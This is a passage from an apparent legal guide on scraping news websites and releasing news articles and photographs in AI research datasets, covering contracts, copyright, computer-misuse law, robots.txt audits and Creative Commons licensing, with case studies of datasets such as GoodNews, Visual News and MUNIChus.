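A team that scrapes a newspaper for months looks more like Verio than like the shopper, particularly if the publisher has written to complain. Researchers have an incentive not to read the terms carefully, since doing so gives the publisher better evidence of knowledge. But ignorance is a poor defence, because a court may find that a professional scraping project should have known that a newspaper has terms. Not knowing the terms is also no answer to a copyright claim.

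Terms may also not bind a scraper because they do not cover the conduct. Bright Data, an Israeli company, scrapes public websites and sells the results. Meta sued it over scraping Facebook and Instagram, and in January 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim. Bright Data had accounts with Meta, but Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Chen read Meta's terms as governing people's use of their accounts, so they did not cover logged-out scraping of public pages. Meta dropped the case the next month.

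That ruling is less helpful to someone scraping the Times, whose terms apply to anyone who uses the site, with or without an account. A logged-out scraper could still argue that no contract was formed, but would struggle to argue that the terms did not cover scraping.

### Promises that copyright law displaces

Even if a publisher's terms of service form a valid contract, their restrictions on scraping may be unenforceable. Contract law is state law, and the US Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are copyright claims under another name. Courts also set aside state law that conflicts with the Act's purposes. Lawyers call both pre-emption.

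X, formerly Twitter, also sued Bright Data. Its users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so X could not sue for copyright infringement and relied on its terms of service instead. Judge Alsup dismissed the suit in May 2024. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system in which it could forbid, or charge for, copying that the Copyright Act might allow as fair use. X's claims about access to its servers failed because it had not described any real harm, but Alsup later let it try again on those claims.

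On the bridge page, the minister's photograph is most like an X post, because the newspaper holds only a licence from the agency. But the newspaper owns the staff reporter's article and can sue for infringement, in which case the builder could plead fair use. If the newspaper could sue for breach of contract instead, it would avoid that defence. That is much the same result that troubled Alsup, though his ruling does not bind other judges.

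The Times's terms specify New York law and courts, so *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) may be more relevant. Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions into search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act displaced the claim, because a promise not to copy protected much the same right as copyright does. The ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later judges.

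An older decision from Chicago, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), supports the opposite view. The Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came with a CD-ROM of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, whereas a contract restricts only the people who agree to it. On that reasoning, the Times could enforce its ban on scraping facts. Samberg and Hennesy are prudent to assume that a contract can take away a researcher's rights, but in New York the publisher's claim looks weaker than their advice might suggest.

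The Times did not sue OpenAI for breach of contract, although the newspaper's terms of service had banned scraping for almost five years. It did bring a state-law claim for unfair competition, which Judge Stein dismissed in April 2025 because the Copyright Act displaced it.

European law offers commercial builders less help of this kind. Ryanair required visitors to tick a box accepting its terms before they searched for flights, and PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison site, scraped the results. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that the directive on databases does not stop owners from restricting the use of their databases by contract when neither copyright nor the database right protects them. A company in Europe can therefore be bound by terms that forbid copying unprotected data.

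A breach might also cost less than the terms imply. The New York Times asks users to cover its costs, including lawyers' fees, for claims arising from their breach. But any claim related to the use of the site "must be filed within one year", a limit that on its face also applies to the newspaper. Under the terms, most disputes go to private arbitration and intellectual property claims go to court. It is debatable which category a contract claim about scraped articles would fall into.

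### Van Buren, hiQ and computer misuse

Publishers and researchers also often bring up the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has, and lets victims sue. A claim under the Act is more alarming than a contract claim because a researcher who broke this law could in principle face criminal charges.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his patrol-car computer to look up a licence plate for money. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to obtain. It did not consider scraping, and in a footnote it left open whether a contract or policy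 can make part of a computer off limits.

The leading scraping case is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. When LinkedIn told it to stop, hiQ sought a court order to keep the profiles available. In April 2022, after reconsidering the case in light of *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit held that visiting pages open to everyone probably does not count as access without authorisation. The court was ruling on a temporary order, so it did not settle the question, and its rulings bind only courts in the western states.

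hiQ still lost. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and by having contractors create fake accounts. The parties settled the following month, with a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ and an order to stop. Scraping public pages is therefore unlikely to be computer misuse in California, but someone who has agreed to a site's terms can be liable for breaching them.

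### Accounts, API keys, subscriptions and paywalls

A publisher can much more easily show that its terms bind a dataset builder who has created an account or registered for an API key, the code that identifies each user of an API. GoodNews and NYTimes800k were both built using the New York Times API, but their full text had to come from the newspaper's web pages. The newspaper's general terms also cover its APIs, so using the API does not avoid the scraping ban.

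API agreements can also determine how researchers release their data. Twitter's developer policy let academics share unlimited post identifiers for non-commercial research but limited how many full posts they could share. In June 2025, X added a ban on using its API or content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. A later version of an agreement may therefore forbid a project that was acceptable when the team registered.

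University subscriptions add another contract, usually between the library and a database supplier. Researchers should ask the library whether that licence permits text mining, whether files may leave the supplier's platform, and whether it includes photographs, since news databases often supply only the text. Some universities also buy access to the Times website itself. The New York Times says these universities may give it information, including addresses, that distinguishes their users from other subscribers. A mass download through a campus account is easy to trace to the university, and sometimes to one person.

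Paywalls raise the legal risk most. A separate part of the Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work, and a builder cannot count on fair use as a defence. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in hiQ does not help either, because it concerned pages open to everyone. Researchers at nonprofit universities have an exemption for text and data mining, but the university must own its copies or have a licence without a time limit. An ordinary newspaper subscription does not qualify because it runs for a fixed term.

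Ziff Davis, another publisher in the OpenAI litigation, argued that ignoring robots.txt also broke the rule on technical measures. Judge Stein rejected this in December 2025, reasoning that the file is only a request to crawlers to stay out, like a "keep off the grass" sign, and does not control access.

### Two research papers that misread the rules

Raza, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) built *HumaniBench*, a benchmark that tests how AI models interpret news pictures. They found articles through Google News RSS feeds between April and September 2024, took the lead image from each, kept about 1,500 pictures, and made some 32,000 test questions from them. Their sources include the Associated Press, Reuters, CNN, The Guardian and The Washington Post. They state that each source's robots.txt "permits non-commercial research crawling" and that their use falls under Canadian fair dealing and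 US fair use.

A robots.txt file cannot grant the permission they describe. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) explains that the file can only allow or disallow named crawlers on particular paths and cannot specify a crawler's purpose. At most, the sources' files did not exclude the program the team used. The statement also omits the sources' terms of service and those of Google, which attaches a notice to its news feeds limiting them to personal, non-commercial use in a feed reader. The appeal to fair dealing and fair use is stronger, but it supports copying for research and barely addresses publishing the result.

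Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, trained a program to detect machine-written articles and ran it on 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites. In their ethics section, they incorrectly write that the Supreme Court's decision in Van Buren established that people may legally scrape publicly accessible information if they do so ethically and without harming the site. They may have had hiQ in mind, which is precedent in the federal circuit that includes Stanford, where they worked. But hiQ concerned only computer misuse, and their statement covers neither copyright nor contract.

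Their conduct was more careful than their legal claim. They checked each site for new articles once a day and sent at most one request every ten seconds. They identified their computers to the sites and linked to a page explaining how to opt out of the study, and no site asked to. They released their model and the web addresses of the articles, but not the articles themselves. At one request every ten seconds, downloading the 444,914 articles in NYTimes800k would take about seven weeks, so polite scraping is practical even for a large dataset.

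### What audits of terms and robots.txt have found

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined about 14,000 websites behind three large text collections used to train language models, including C4, which Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They combined the largest sources in each collection, 3,950 sites in total, with a random sample of 10,000 smaller ones. Using the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, they traced each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024, and used software to sort the terms by how restrictive they were.

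By April 2024, terms of service barred crawling or AI use for 45% of the text in C4, while robots.txt files fully excluded at least one AI organisation's crawler from about 5%. The 45% figure could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, but the gap between the two figures is much larger than that. Robots.txt restrictions were changing faster than terms of service. Among the largest sources, the share of news text under a full robots.txt exclusion rose from 3% to nearly 45% in about a year.

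Sites' terms of service and robots.txt files often did not match. In the largest C4 sources, 35.1% of the text came from sites whose terms forbade crawling but whose robots.txt did not. Another 20.3% came from sites with a restrictive robots.txt and no terms. Longpre and colleagues also found sites that tried to exclude Anthropic's crawler under names the company said it did not use. A builder who checks only the terms or only robots.txt will often misunderstand what the owner wants.

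These figures describe restrictions in 2024 on pages that Common Crawl copied in 2019, so they do not show that 45% of C4 was collected in violation of the terms in force in 2019.

More recent measurements cover only robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to select 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, then checked their robots.txt files for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share was 23% in archived copies from September 2023.

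Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, report a lower figure. In September 2025, 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets excluded GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. The figure is lower mostly because they looked at a single crawler and included unreliable outlets. Among outlets rated highly for factual reporting, it rises to 55.4%. They also found that some newspapers, including The Washington Post and Le Monde, admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but excluded other crawlers.

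News sites are unusual in this respect. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026 and found that 3.2% excluded an AI training crawler. They sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, and they warn that their result does not apply to publishers. The contrast with news sites is still plausible, because startups want strangers to read their marketing pages, while newspapers sell their pages.

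These exclusions don't directly determine whether a university team may run its own scraper. A robots.txt file that excludes only GPTBot does not exclude a program with another name, although the site's owner might well object to both. The team is more directly affected if it downloads its news from Common Crawl, because between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites excluded Common Crawl's crawler.

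It is also becoming harder to tell whether a block reflects the wishes of the site's owner or of its service provider. Chowdhury reports that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of the web, would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising. This would apply to every new site it takes on, unless the owner opts out. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is still drafting a common vocabulary that will express owners' preferences but not enforce them.

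### Checking a publisher's terms before collecting

A dataset builder can do most of the necessary checking in an afternoon for each publisher:

1. **Save the terms and the robots.txt file, with the date.** The Times's changes take effect as soon as it posts them, so a project that runs for months should save new copies regularly. Someone reusing an older corpus should look up the version in force when its builders collected it.
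2. **Read the agreements for any API, feed or subscription.** These are the contracts a court is most likely to enforce, because someone registered or signed. The library can supply the terms of its own licences.
3. **Look for material from other owners.** The New York Times states that the Associated Press and Reuters supply some of its content. Photo credits show which pictures need a separate request, although a missing credit does not prove that the publisher owns the picture.
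4. **Write down every reservation of rights.** This includes robots.txt rules for all crawlers as well as those for named ones, any notice in the page code, and clauses such as the Times's reservation under Article 4. A company in Europe may need this record to show that it respected opt-outs, and a university can use it to explain why it relied on a research exception instead.
5. **Ask.** The Times has a rights and permissions department and requires consent in writing. The request should name each of the four acts, since a publisher may agree to training on the articles but refuse to let anyone pass them on. Silence is not consent, but a refusal leaves the builder no worse off under copyright law, and a publisher that says yes removes the doubt about its own material.

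## Whether news photographs may be passed on in a dataset

Passing on photographs is the hardest of the four acts to defend without permission. A builder who keeps the files on its own servers knows who uses them and why. Posting them for download gives complete pictures to people whose purposes nobody has checked, some of whom might otherwise have paid for them.

Suppose the team that scraped the bridge page posts its pictures online, including the agency's photograph of the transport minister. A company that wants captioned news pictures for training can then take them from the university instead of licensing them from the agency. Small copies would work nearly as well for training. *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* shrank every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped it further before its captioning model processed it. Newer models use larger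 pictures, but still much smaller ones than a front page needs. Shrinking photographs before release therefore protects an agency's sales to newspapers much better than its sales to AI companies.

In two cases, the Second Circuit rejected fair use where the copier passed the works on to other people. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), a monitoring company recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and let subscribers search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox did not challenge the search. The court held that the clips were not fair use because they gave subscribers nearly everything they wanted from Fox's broadcasts and cost Fox licence fees. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a non-profit library lent scanned books for free. Although the court accepted that the lending was not commercial, it rejected fair use because readers got the whole book in place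 of the publishers' own ebooks.

A free academic download of photographs has much the same weakness as the Internet Archive's lending. The researchers can answer that people who study captioning do not want the pictures as news. That is reasonable for a release limited to researchers, but an open download does not limit who takes the files or what they do with them.

### Links instead of files

In a link-only release, the builder shares the web addresses of the pictures, and each user downloads them from the news publisher's server. GoodNews lists about 466,000 image addresses. Tran and colleagues downloaded 463,000 of the pictures, or 99.2% by their count, and the remaining links were broken. They retested the earlier captioning programs on this slightly smaller set and got the same scores to the nearest whole number, so the missing pictures had little effect on comparisons between papers.

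A dataset released as a list of links contains no photographs. The newspaper can still delete a picture or refuse automated requests, and each user has to justify their own copying. But at one request every ten seconds, each team would need about 54 days to fetch the GoodNews pictures, and the newspaper would have to serve them all again for every team. If a local paper closes and someone else buys its domain, the new owner decides what the old links deliver. The dataset's builder can publish a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that users can check whether they have fetched the original.

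The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, releases the web addresses of images and articles, along with labels generated by Google's image-recognition software, but not the images themselves. It refers users to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for pictures that have disappeared. This helps researchers reproduce a study, but it removes one of the main protections of a link-only release, because users can still obtain a picture that the newspaper has withdrawn.

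Some "link-only" datasets link to the photographs but include full copies of the articles, which protects photographers better than reporters. According to Tran and colleagues, the GoodNews team released the articles and captions as text but the pictures only as links. One of the team later posted the picture files too, after users complained about missing images. For *Visual News* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues gathered 1,080,595 images from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post, and released links to them along with the text. The 623,364 articles average 773 words each, or about 480 million words in total.

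Other dataset builders have applied the method consistently. TIB, a German national library, hosts the *News400 Dataset* in its repository. The dataset has links to the news texts and images, and the names that a program recognised in the articles. For *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 88,859 articles from The New York Times and The Guardian to help journalists work out when and where a photograph was taken. They publish their code and the article addresses but not the articles, and rely on section 60d of the German Copyright Act for their own access. Withholding the articles is sensible, since section 60d does not cover publishing copies to everyone.

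### Downloads and gated access

A direct download gives every user identical files, which is its main advantage for research. In *N24News*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2021) assembled 61,218 New York Times articles with one picture each, to sort news into 24 sections, and said they would put the dataset on the code-sharing site GitHub. They describe the newspaper's API as a service for scientific research but, as with NYTimes800k, took the articles from the web pages, at least some of them after the newspaper had banned scraping.

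A dataset's licence can make users too confident that they may reuse everything in it. Tonglet and colleagues note that the builders of TARA, a collection of 15,429 New York Times images, offer it under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. The builders can license their own labels this way, but not the photographs.

Under gated access, people have to apply and accept conditions. Lee, Han and Park use this method for K-News-Stance-MM, a set of 1,816 Korean articles with their photographs, each labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral on an issue (*Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation*, 2026). Applicants must describe their research purpose and agree to use the data only for non-commercial academic research. They may not pass it on. The team also removed the names of private individuals and checked every sample by hand, which would not be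 feasible for a million articles.

The access gate deals with the objection that the builder cannot know what recipients will do, but it does not supply the publishers' permission. The agreement forbids users to pass on other people's photographs, which the team itself does. The team also provides machine translations of the dataset into English, Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic. Translation is a separate right of the copyright owner, so these versions need their own justification.

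Lee and colleagues' results suggest that some builders could leave the photographs out. The best existing model they tested judged an article's stance correctly 71.2% of the time from the text alone and 71.9% of the time with the published photograph. In a test with 200 readers, those who saw a headline and opening sentences with the original photograph did slightly worse than those who saw no picture, at 28.0% against 30.7%. Photographs matter more in other tasks. Adding the picture to the headline raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' classifier from 72.0% to 79.4%, although the gain shrank to about two points when the classifier had the whole article. Captioning can't be studied without pictures. A builder considering a risky release should therefore first measure how much the pictures add.

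### Search without full copies

A builder can also keep the collection and let other people search it. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) indexes 1.357 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, from August 2016 to April 2026. Researchers can search for any phrase in a fraction of a second through a public interface, which returns pointers to the matching articles instead of their text. Two teams can then define the same corpus by exchanging a list of identifiers.

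Infini-News protects publishers less than this description suggests. People with an institutional affiliation and a stated research purpose can also download the full text, for academic use only. They can download the index files too, and one of the two index types, the FM-index, stores the text in a compressed, rearranged form from which a program can rebuild the original. Sharing an FM-index is therefore close to sharing the articles. Lazzaroni and colleagues say they intend the gated release to operate within "research exceptions recognized in most jurisdictions". That is optimistic, because many of those exceptions cover making copies for analysis but barely address passing them on to others.

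Infini-News contains no photographs. A version with photographs could let users search by description and receive the web address of each match, or let them run their own programs on the server that holds the photographs. Someone would have to pay for the server, whereas a list of links costs almost nothing to host.

### Licensed and public-domain newspapers

Permission from the publisher removes most of the doubt about text. The Washington Post lets the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distribute a corpus of the newspaper's articles, for research on search engines, to organisations that sign an agreement. The corpus contains 728,626 articles, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of news datasets. Even with this permission, it supplies only links to the photographs. Licensed collections also make research harder to check. Lazzaroni and colleagues point out that commercial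 archives such as Factiva and LexisNexis limit how much researchers may retrieve and forbid them to share corpora between teams.

Old newspapers avoid the problem of multiple owners. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2026) describes a dataset that Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative and Boston Public Library made from 1,473,635 newspaper scans dated 1795 to 1930. US copyright has expired on everything published before 1931, so nobody needs to find out whether a picture came from a staff photographer or an agency. The cutoff moves forward every 1 January, and works published in 1931 will enter the public domain in 2027.

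The dataset contains the text of each item with its type and position on the page. The team estimates that the processing would cost about $25,000 on rented computers, so a library could afford to do the same with its own collection. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that copyright may survive in other countries. In Germany, for example, it can last for 70 years after the author's death, so pictures taken in 1930 by a photographer who died in 1990 might still be protected. The larger drawback is for research on current events, because a model trained only on these papers would have no information about the past 95 years.

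The datasets differ more in what their builders release than in how they collected it:

| Dataset | Source | Size | What the builders release | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodNews | The New York Times, 2010–2018 | 466,000 images | Articles, captions and image addresses; later, image files | Data "freely available" online |
| NYTimes800k | The New York Times, 2005–2019 | 792,971 images | Dataset offered through GitHub | Newspaper's public API |
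| Visual News | The Guardian, BBC, USA Today, The Washington Post | 1,080,595 images | Text and image links | Images "publicly available" |
| N24News | The New York Times, 2010–2020 | 61,218 articles, one image each | Dataset promised on GitHub | API for scientific research |
| TARA | The New York Times | 15,429 images | Dataset under Apache 2.0 | The builders' own licence |
| NewsRECON corpus | The New York Times, The Guardian | 88,859 articles | Code and article addresses | Section 60d, for access |
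| K-News-Stance-MM | Naver News, South Korea | 1,816 articles with images | Files, to approved applicants | Signed agreement, academic use only |
| Infini-News | Common Crawl's news archive | 1.357 billion articles, no images | Search; full text to approved applicants | Research exceptions |
| Institutional Newspapers | Boston Public Library, 1795–1930 | 1,473,635 scans | Text and layout data | US public domain |

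The stated basis for the first four datasets in the table is, in effect, that the material was accessible. This explains how the builders obtained the photographs but gives no legal basis for passing them on.

### Links, thumbnails and embedded pictures

American law treats a link to a photograph much more leniently than a copy. In the leading case, *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued Google and Amazon over image search. Google kept small versions of the pictures on its own servers. When a user clicked on one, the user's browser fetched the full-size picture from the website that hosted it and showed it in a frame on Google's page. Applying what is known as the server test, the Ninth Circuit held that Google did not display the full-size pictures, because it did not store them and only told the browser where to find them.

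The court held in *Hunley v. Instagram* (2023) that the same test applies to news sites. Time and BuzzFeed News had embedded Instagram posts by the photographers Matthew Brauer and Alexis Hunley. Readers saw the photographs inside the articles while the files stayed on Instagram's servers. Because neither publication had stored a copy, neither had infringed the display right, and Instagram could not be liable for helping them.

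Some judges elsewhere reject the server test. In *Goldman v. Breitbart* (2018), a federal judge in Manhattan held that news sites could infringe by embedding tweets that contained a photograph of Tom Brady. A plain list of addresses is safer than embedding because it shows the reader no picture. But many dataset hosts offer a preview page, and if that page loads the photographs, it does what the judge in *Goldman* held could infringe.

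Distributing a list of links can still lead to liability if it helps other people infringe. In Perfect 10, the Ninth Circuit said that Google could be liable if it knew that specific infringing pictures were available through its search engine, could take simple measures to limit the damage, and failed to do so. The GoodNews paper offers scripts as well as addresses, and notes that the scripts could fetch 167 years' worth of news. The scripts help nobody infringe if users' own copying is fair use, but if it isn't, a dataset builder who ignores a letter naming particular photographs is in a weak position, because deleting their addresses takes minutes.

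Google won on thumbnails for a different reason. It had copied and displayed them, but the court found this was fair use because the thumbnails helped people find information on the web. A dataset builder can't rely on that reasoning merely by shrinking the files. Google's thumbnails led users to the sites that published the originals, but a company that receives a folder of small news photographs can train on them and has no reason to visit the newspaper's site.

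European law reaches a similar result on links, but for different reasons. In *Svensson* (2014), Swedish journalists objected to a website that linked to their newspaper articles, and the Court of Justice held that linking to freely accessible works did not need their permission. Two years later, in a case about leaked Playboy photographs, *GS Media*, the court held that a link to pictures posted without the owner's consent can infringe if the person linking knew or should have known that consent was missing. Courts presume this knowledge if the link is for profit. News datasets usually link to the publisher's own site, which reduces this risk, although a newspaper's licence for a wire photograph may have expired while the picture is still online.

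### The Haiti photographs

Agence France-Presse, one of the agencies whose pictures dataset builders copy, lost a case about pictures it took from the web. Daniel Morel, a photojournalist in Port-au-Prince, photographed the earthquake of January 2010 and posted the pictures on Twitter through an image-sharing service. Another user copied them and presented them as his own. AFP took the pictures from that user's account, credited the pictures to him, and sent them to its clients and to Getty Images, which licensed them to news organisations.

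AFP argued that Twitter's terms, which encouraged reuse of posts, had given it a licence. In January 2013 Judge Alison Nathan rejected the argument because the terms did not let a news agency take and sell a user's photographs. She also held The Washington Post liable for publishing them. That November a jury found that AFP and Getty had infringed wilfully and awarded Morel $1.2 million in statutory damages, the maximum of $150,000 for each of eight pictures.

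A university does not sell to Morel's natural customers, as AFP and Getty did, so a judge would probably treat an academic release less harshly. The rest of the case applies quite closely to datasets. AFP's clients got no rights from AFP because AFP had none to give, and people who download a photograph dataset are in the same position. The Post's liability shows that a recipient can infringe without knowing that the supplier lacked permission. Everyone who received the pictures also received AFP's wrong credit.

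Getty went on licensing some of the photographs after AFP had told it to remove them, even though the two companies had a contract and staff whose job was to handle such notices. A doctoral student who posts a dataset has no such contract or staff, and would probably find it harder to withdraw photographs already passed on.

### LAION, Common Crawl and Books3

LAION-5B is the best-known dataset released as links rather than images. The German courts in Kneschke's case did not have to decide whether LAION could publish its links. The argument for passing on links to news photographs is stronger in one respect, because those links lead to newspapers' own sites, while LAION's links lead to wherever Common Crawl found a picture, including sites that had copied it from someone else.

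News editors have also checked the pictures. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and issued a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, but people who had already downloaded the original version could keep it. Such material is much less likely in a newspaper's archive, though a news photograph can still harm the person it shows.

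News datasets have a weaker case than LAION for passing on the accompanying text and for not asking permission. Most of LAION's descriptions are short labels, while GoodNews and Visual News pass on whole articles. LAION could not have written to the owners of billions of pictures, but Visual News had only four publishers to contact, even if those publishers could not have given permission on behalf of every agency.

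Common Crawl's news archive distributes the code and text of news pages, but not normally the photographs. It has a broader purpose than a captioning dataset, with uses from linguistics to tracing propaganda. The argument for distributing photograph files is weaker than Common Crawl's argument for distributing text, because agencies sell those files individually.

Publishers who have asked Common Crawl to remove their articles also have to contend with projects that reuse its archive. Lazzaroni and colleagues found that the archive's monthly volume peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and dropped from around mid-2023, when many publishers began to exclude its crawler, though they do not claim that one caused the other. The earlier articles remain in the archive, and anyone can process them again, as Infini-News has done. Lazzaroni and colleagues praise the archive because its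 records remain stable, unlike those of commercial databases that drop a newspaper when a contract ends. A historian would agree with them, but this stability means that a publisher cannot withdraw its articles by ending a contract.

Books3 is the comparison most favourable to builders of news datasets. It contained the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site, and in 2020 the research group EleutherAI included it in The Pile, a free collection for training language models. Meta used it to train the first Llama models. A Danish anti-piracy group got the main host to remove Books3 in August 2023, but by then copies were circulating elsewhere and companies had finished training on it. Newspapers themselves put their photographs on open pages, so a builder can collect them without using a pirate site. That advantage concerns only how the builder obtained the material, since a user who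 downloads either kind of dataset receives complete works.

### Whether takedowns and research-only conditions are enough

Many dataset builders offer to remove material if an owner complains. Under US law, a website that hosts other people's uploads can avoid damages if it removes material promptly after a proper notice. This protects companies such as GitHub, but not the researcher who chose the photographs and uploaded them.

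The offer also leaves owners to find their own pictures. A Guardian photographer's work may be among the 602,572 Guardian images in Visual News or the more than 400,000 images that the *OpenEvents V1 Dataset* takes from The Guardian and CNN. A BBC photographer would have to check Visual News and MUNIChus. Neither is likely to have heard of these datasets, and a successful request removes the picture only from future downloads, as happened with Books3.

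Takedown works better as a remedy for mistakes. Cargnelutti and colleagues first checked the date of each issue against library records, then invited owners to report anything wrongly included. The invitation covers the few errors a careful check will miss. If a dataset was never cleared, honoring owners' requests could empty it.

Research-only conditions help with fair use, because they make it more likely that recipients will study the photographs and less likely that the release will replace a sale. However, they bind only the people who accept them. If an applicant leaks the files, the builder may have a claim for breach of contract, but the photographer cannot get the picture back and has grounds for a claim against both the applicant and the builder. Conditions also do not replace permission where the law requires it. In Britain, transferring section 29A copies requires the owners'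 authorisation, however strict the agreement with recipients. In Germany, filling in an access form does not make an outsider part of the team's research project.

With gated access, unlike an open download, the builder knows whom to contact when a photograph has to be removed. The access agreement can require recipients to delete it and confirm that they have done so. Keeping the photographs on one server and letting approved researchers run their programs there would work better still, since the builder would hold the only copy.

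## What attribution, non-commercial and share-alike licences do to a news dataset

Dataset builders who do not make users apply for access often attach a public licence to the dataset, usually one from Creative Commons, a non-profit that has offered free standard licences since 2002. A photographer can use such a licence to let strangers copy a picture, but a dataset builder who puts it on other people's pictures gives users far fewer rights.

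### What the four conditions require

All six Creative Commons licences require attribution (BY), so anyone who shares the work must name its creator, keep its copyright notice, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. The non-commercial (NC) condition limits use to purposes "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This applies whoever the user is, so a university can breach the condition by selling copies.

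Share-alike (SA) lets people publish altered versions, but only under the same licence or one that Creative Commons has approved as equivalent. No derivatives (ND) lets people share the work only as it is, although they may alter it in private. No licence combines SA with ND, because SA sets a rule for sharing altered versions and ND forbids sharing them.

Lawyers call an altered version of a work an adaptation if making it requires the copyright owner's permission. Translating an article creates an adaptation, but correcting a spelling mistake in it or saving a photograph in another file format does not.

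Two limits in Creative Commons' BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence matter more to a dataset builder than its conditions do. The licence does not apply where an exception such as fair use already permits the use, and it covers only the rights "that the Licensor has authority to license". The licensor does not promise to own the work, so a user who relies on a licence from someone without those rights will find it hard to recover losses from that person.

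### The builder's licence and the owners' rights

If the university team labels the people in the bridge page's photographs as engineers, officials or residents, it may own the copyright in those labels and in the selection and arrangement of the dataset. The newspaper, the freelancer and the agency keep their rights in the articles and pictures, so a CC BY licence that the team puts on the dataset covers only the team's own contributions.

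Creative Commons' *4.4 Remixing CC-Licensed Work* gives the example of a poetry anthology. The editor can license the introduction, the cover and the order of the poems, but the poems "are not yours to license". The lesson compares a collection to a TV dinner, in which each food has its own compartment, and an adaptation to a smoothie. Most news datasets are collections, because each article and photograph remains a separate record.

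ERCIM News notes that copyright does not protect AI output without sufficient human input, so nobody can put a Creative Commons licence on it. If AI generated the labels in a news dataset, the team that built it may be able to license only its selection and arrangement of the material.

*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) describes one team that respected this limit and one that did not. The first released the videos it had obtained from the Chinese platform Kuaishou under a licence, on the advice of the company's lawyers, but declined to license those it had collected from YouTube. The second built MineDojo, a dataset about the game Minecraft, from YouTube, Reddit and a wiki that uses CC BY-SA, and applied new licences to the whole dataset.

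### MUNIChus and the BBC

*MUNIChus*, a project led from Lancaster University, used its own scraper to collect BBC articles and pictures published before 31 December 2024 in nine languages, including English, Arabic, Sinhala and Urdu. The team presented the dataset in March 2026 under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Its ethics statement asserts that the scraping "adhered to the site's terms of service" and that the licence "prevents users from altering the instances in the dataset".

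The first assertion is hard to reconcile with the BBC's terms. In January 2021 the BBC (2021) already required permission to use its photographs and other content, and told people to share only items with a share or embed button. By July 2025 the BBC (2025) had added AI training and computer analysis to the uses that need permission. The team does not mention having permission.

The 2021 terms treated copyright exceptions as cases in which people already had permission, so on a more generous reading section 29A, the British research exception, may have excused the copying, though not the release.

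Even the BBC could not have authorised the whole MUNIChus release. It warns that it does not own most of the pictures on the BBC News site and that the owner's credit often appears in the corner. It refuses commercial use of those pictures for the same reason. The dataset's non-commercial condition is consistent with that refusal, but it does not replace permission from the agencies and photographers. A researcher who downloads MUNIChus therefore needs another legal basis for using the pictures, such as fair use or a research exception.

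The team could at least have asked about the BBC's own material. The BBC's guidelines on reusing its output require staff to consult a legal team about any outside request to use that output in AI. The rule covers the World Service, which produces most of the BBC's journalism in other languages.

The second assertion is wrong. BY-NC-SA expressly lets people make and share altered versions for non-commercial purposes, and SA only requires them to use the same licence. As far as the team's own rights go, anyone could translate the Sinhala captions into Tamil and publish the result on those terms. The team seems to have had ND in mind, which would have stopped people from publishing corrected or translated captions. A benchmark in nine languages might well need both.

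Users also cannot tell from the paper how much material the licence is meant to cover. The paper claims more than 700,000 images, but the training and test sets contain 154,307. It gives an average of 3.61 images per article, which is the unweighted average of the figures for the nine languages. Even at that rate, all 58,663 articles would have only about 212,000 images.

### Merging openly licensed news

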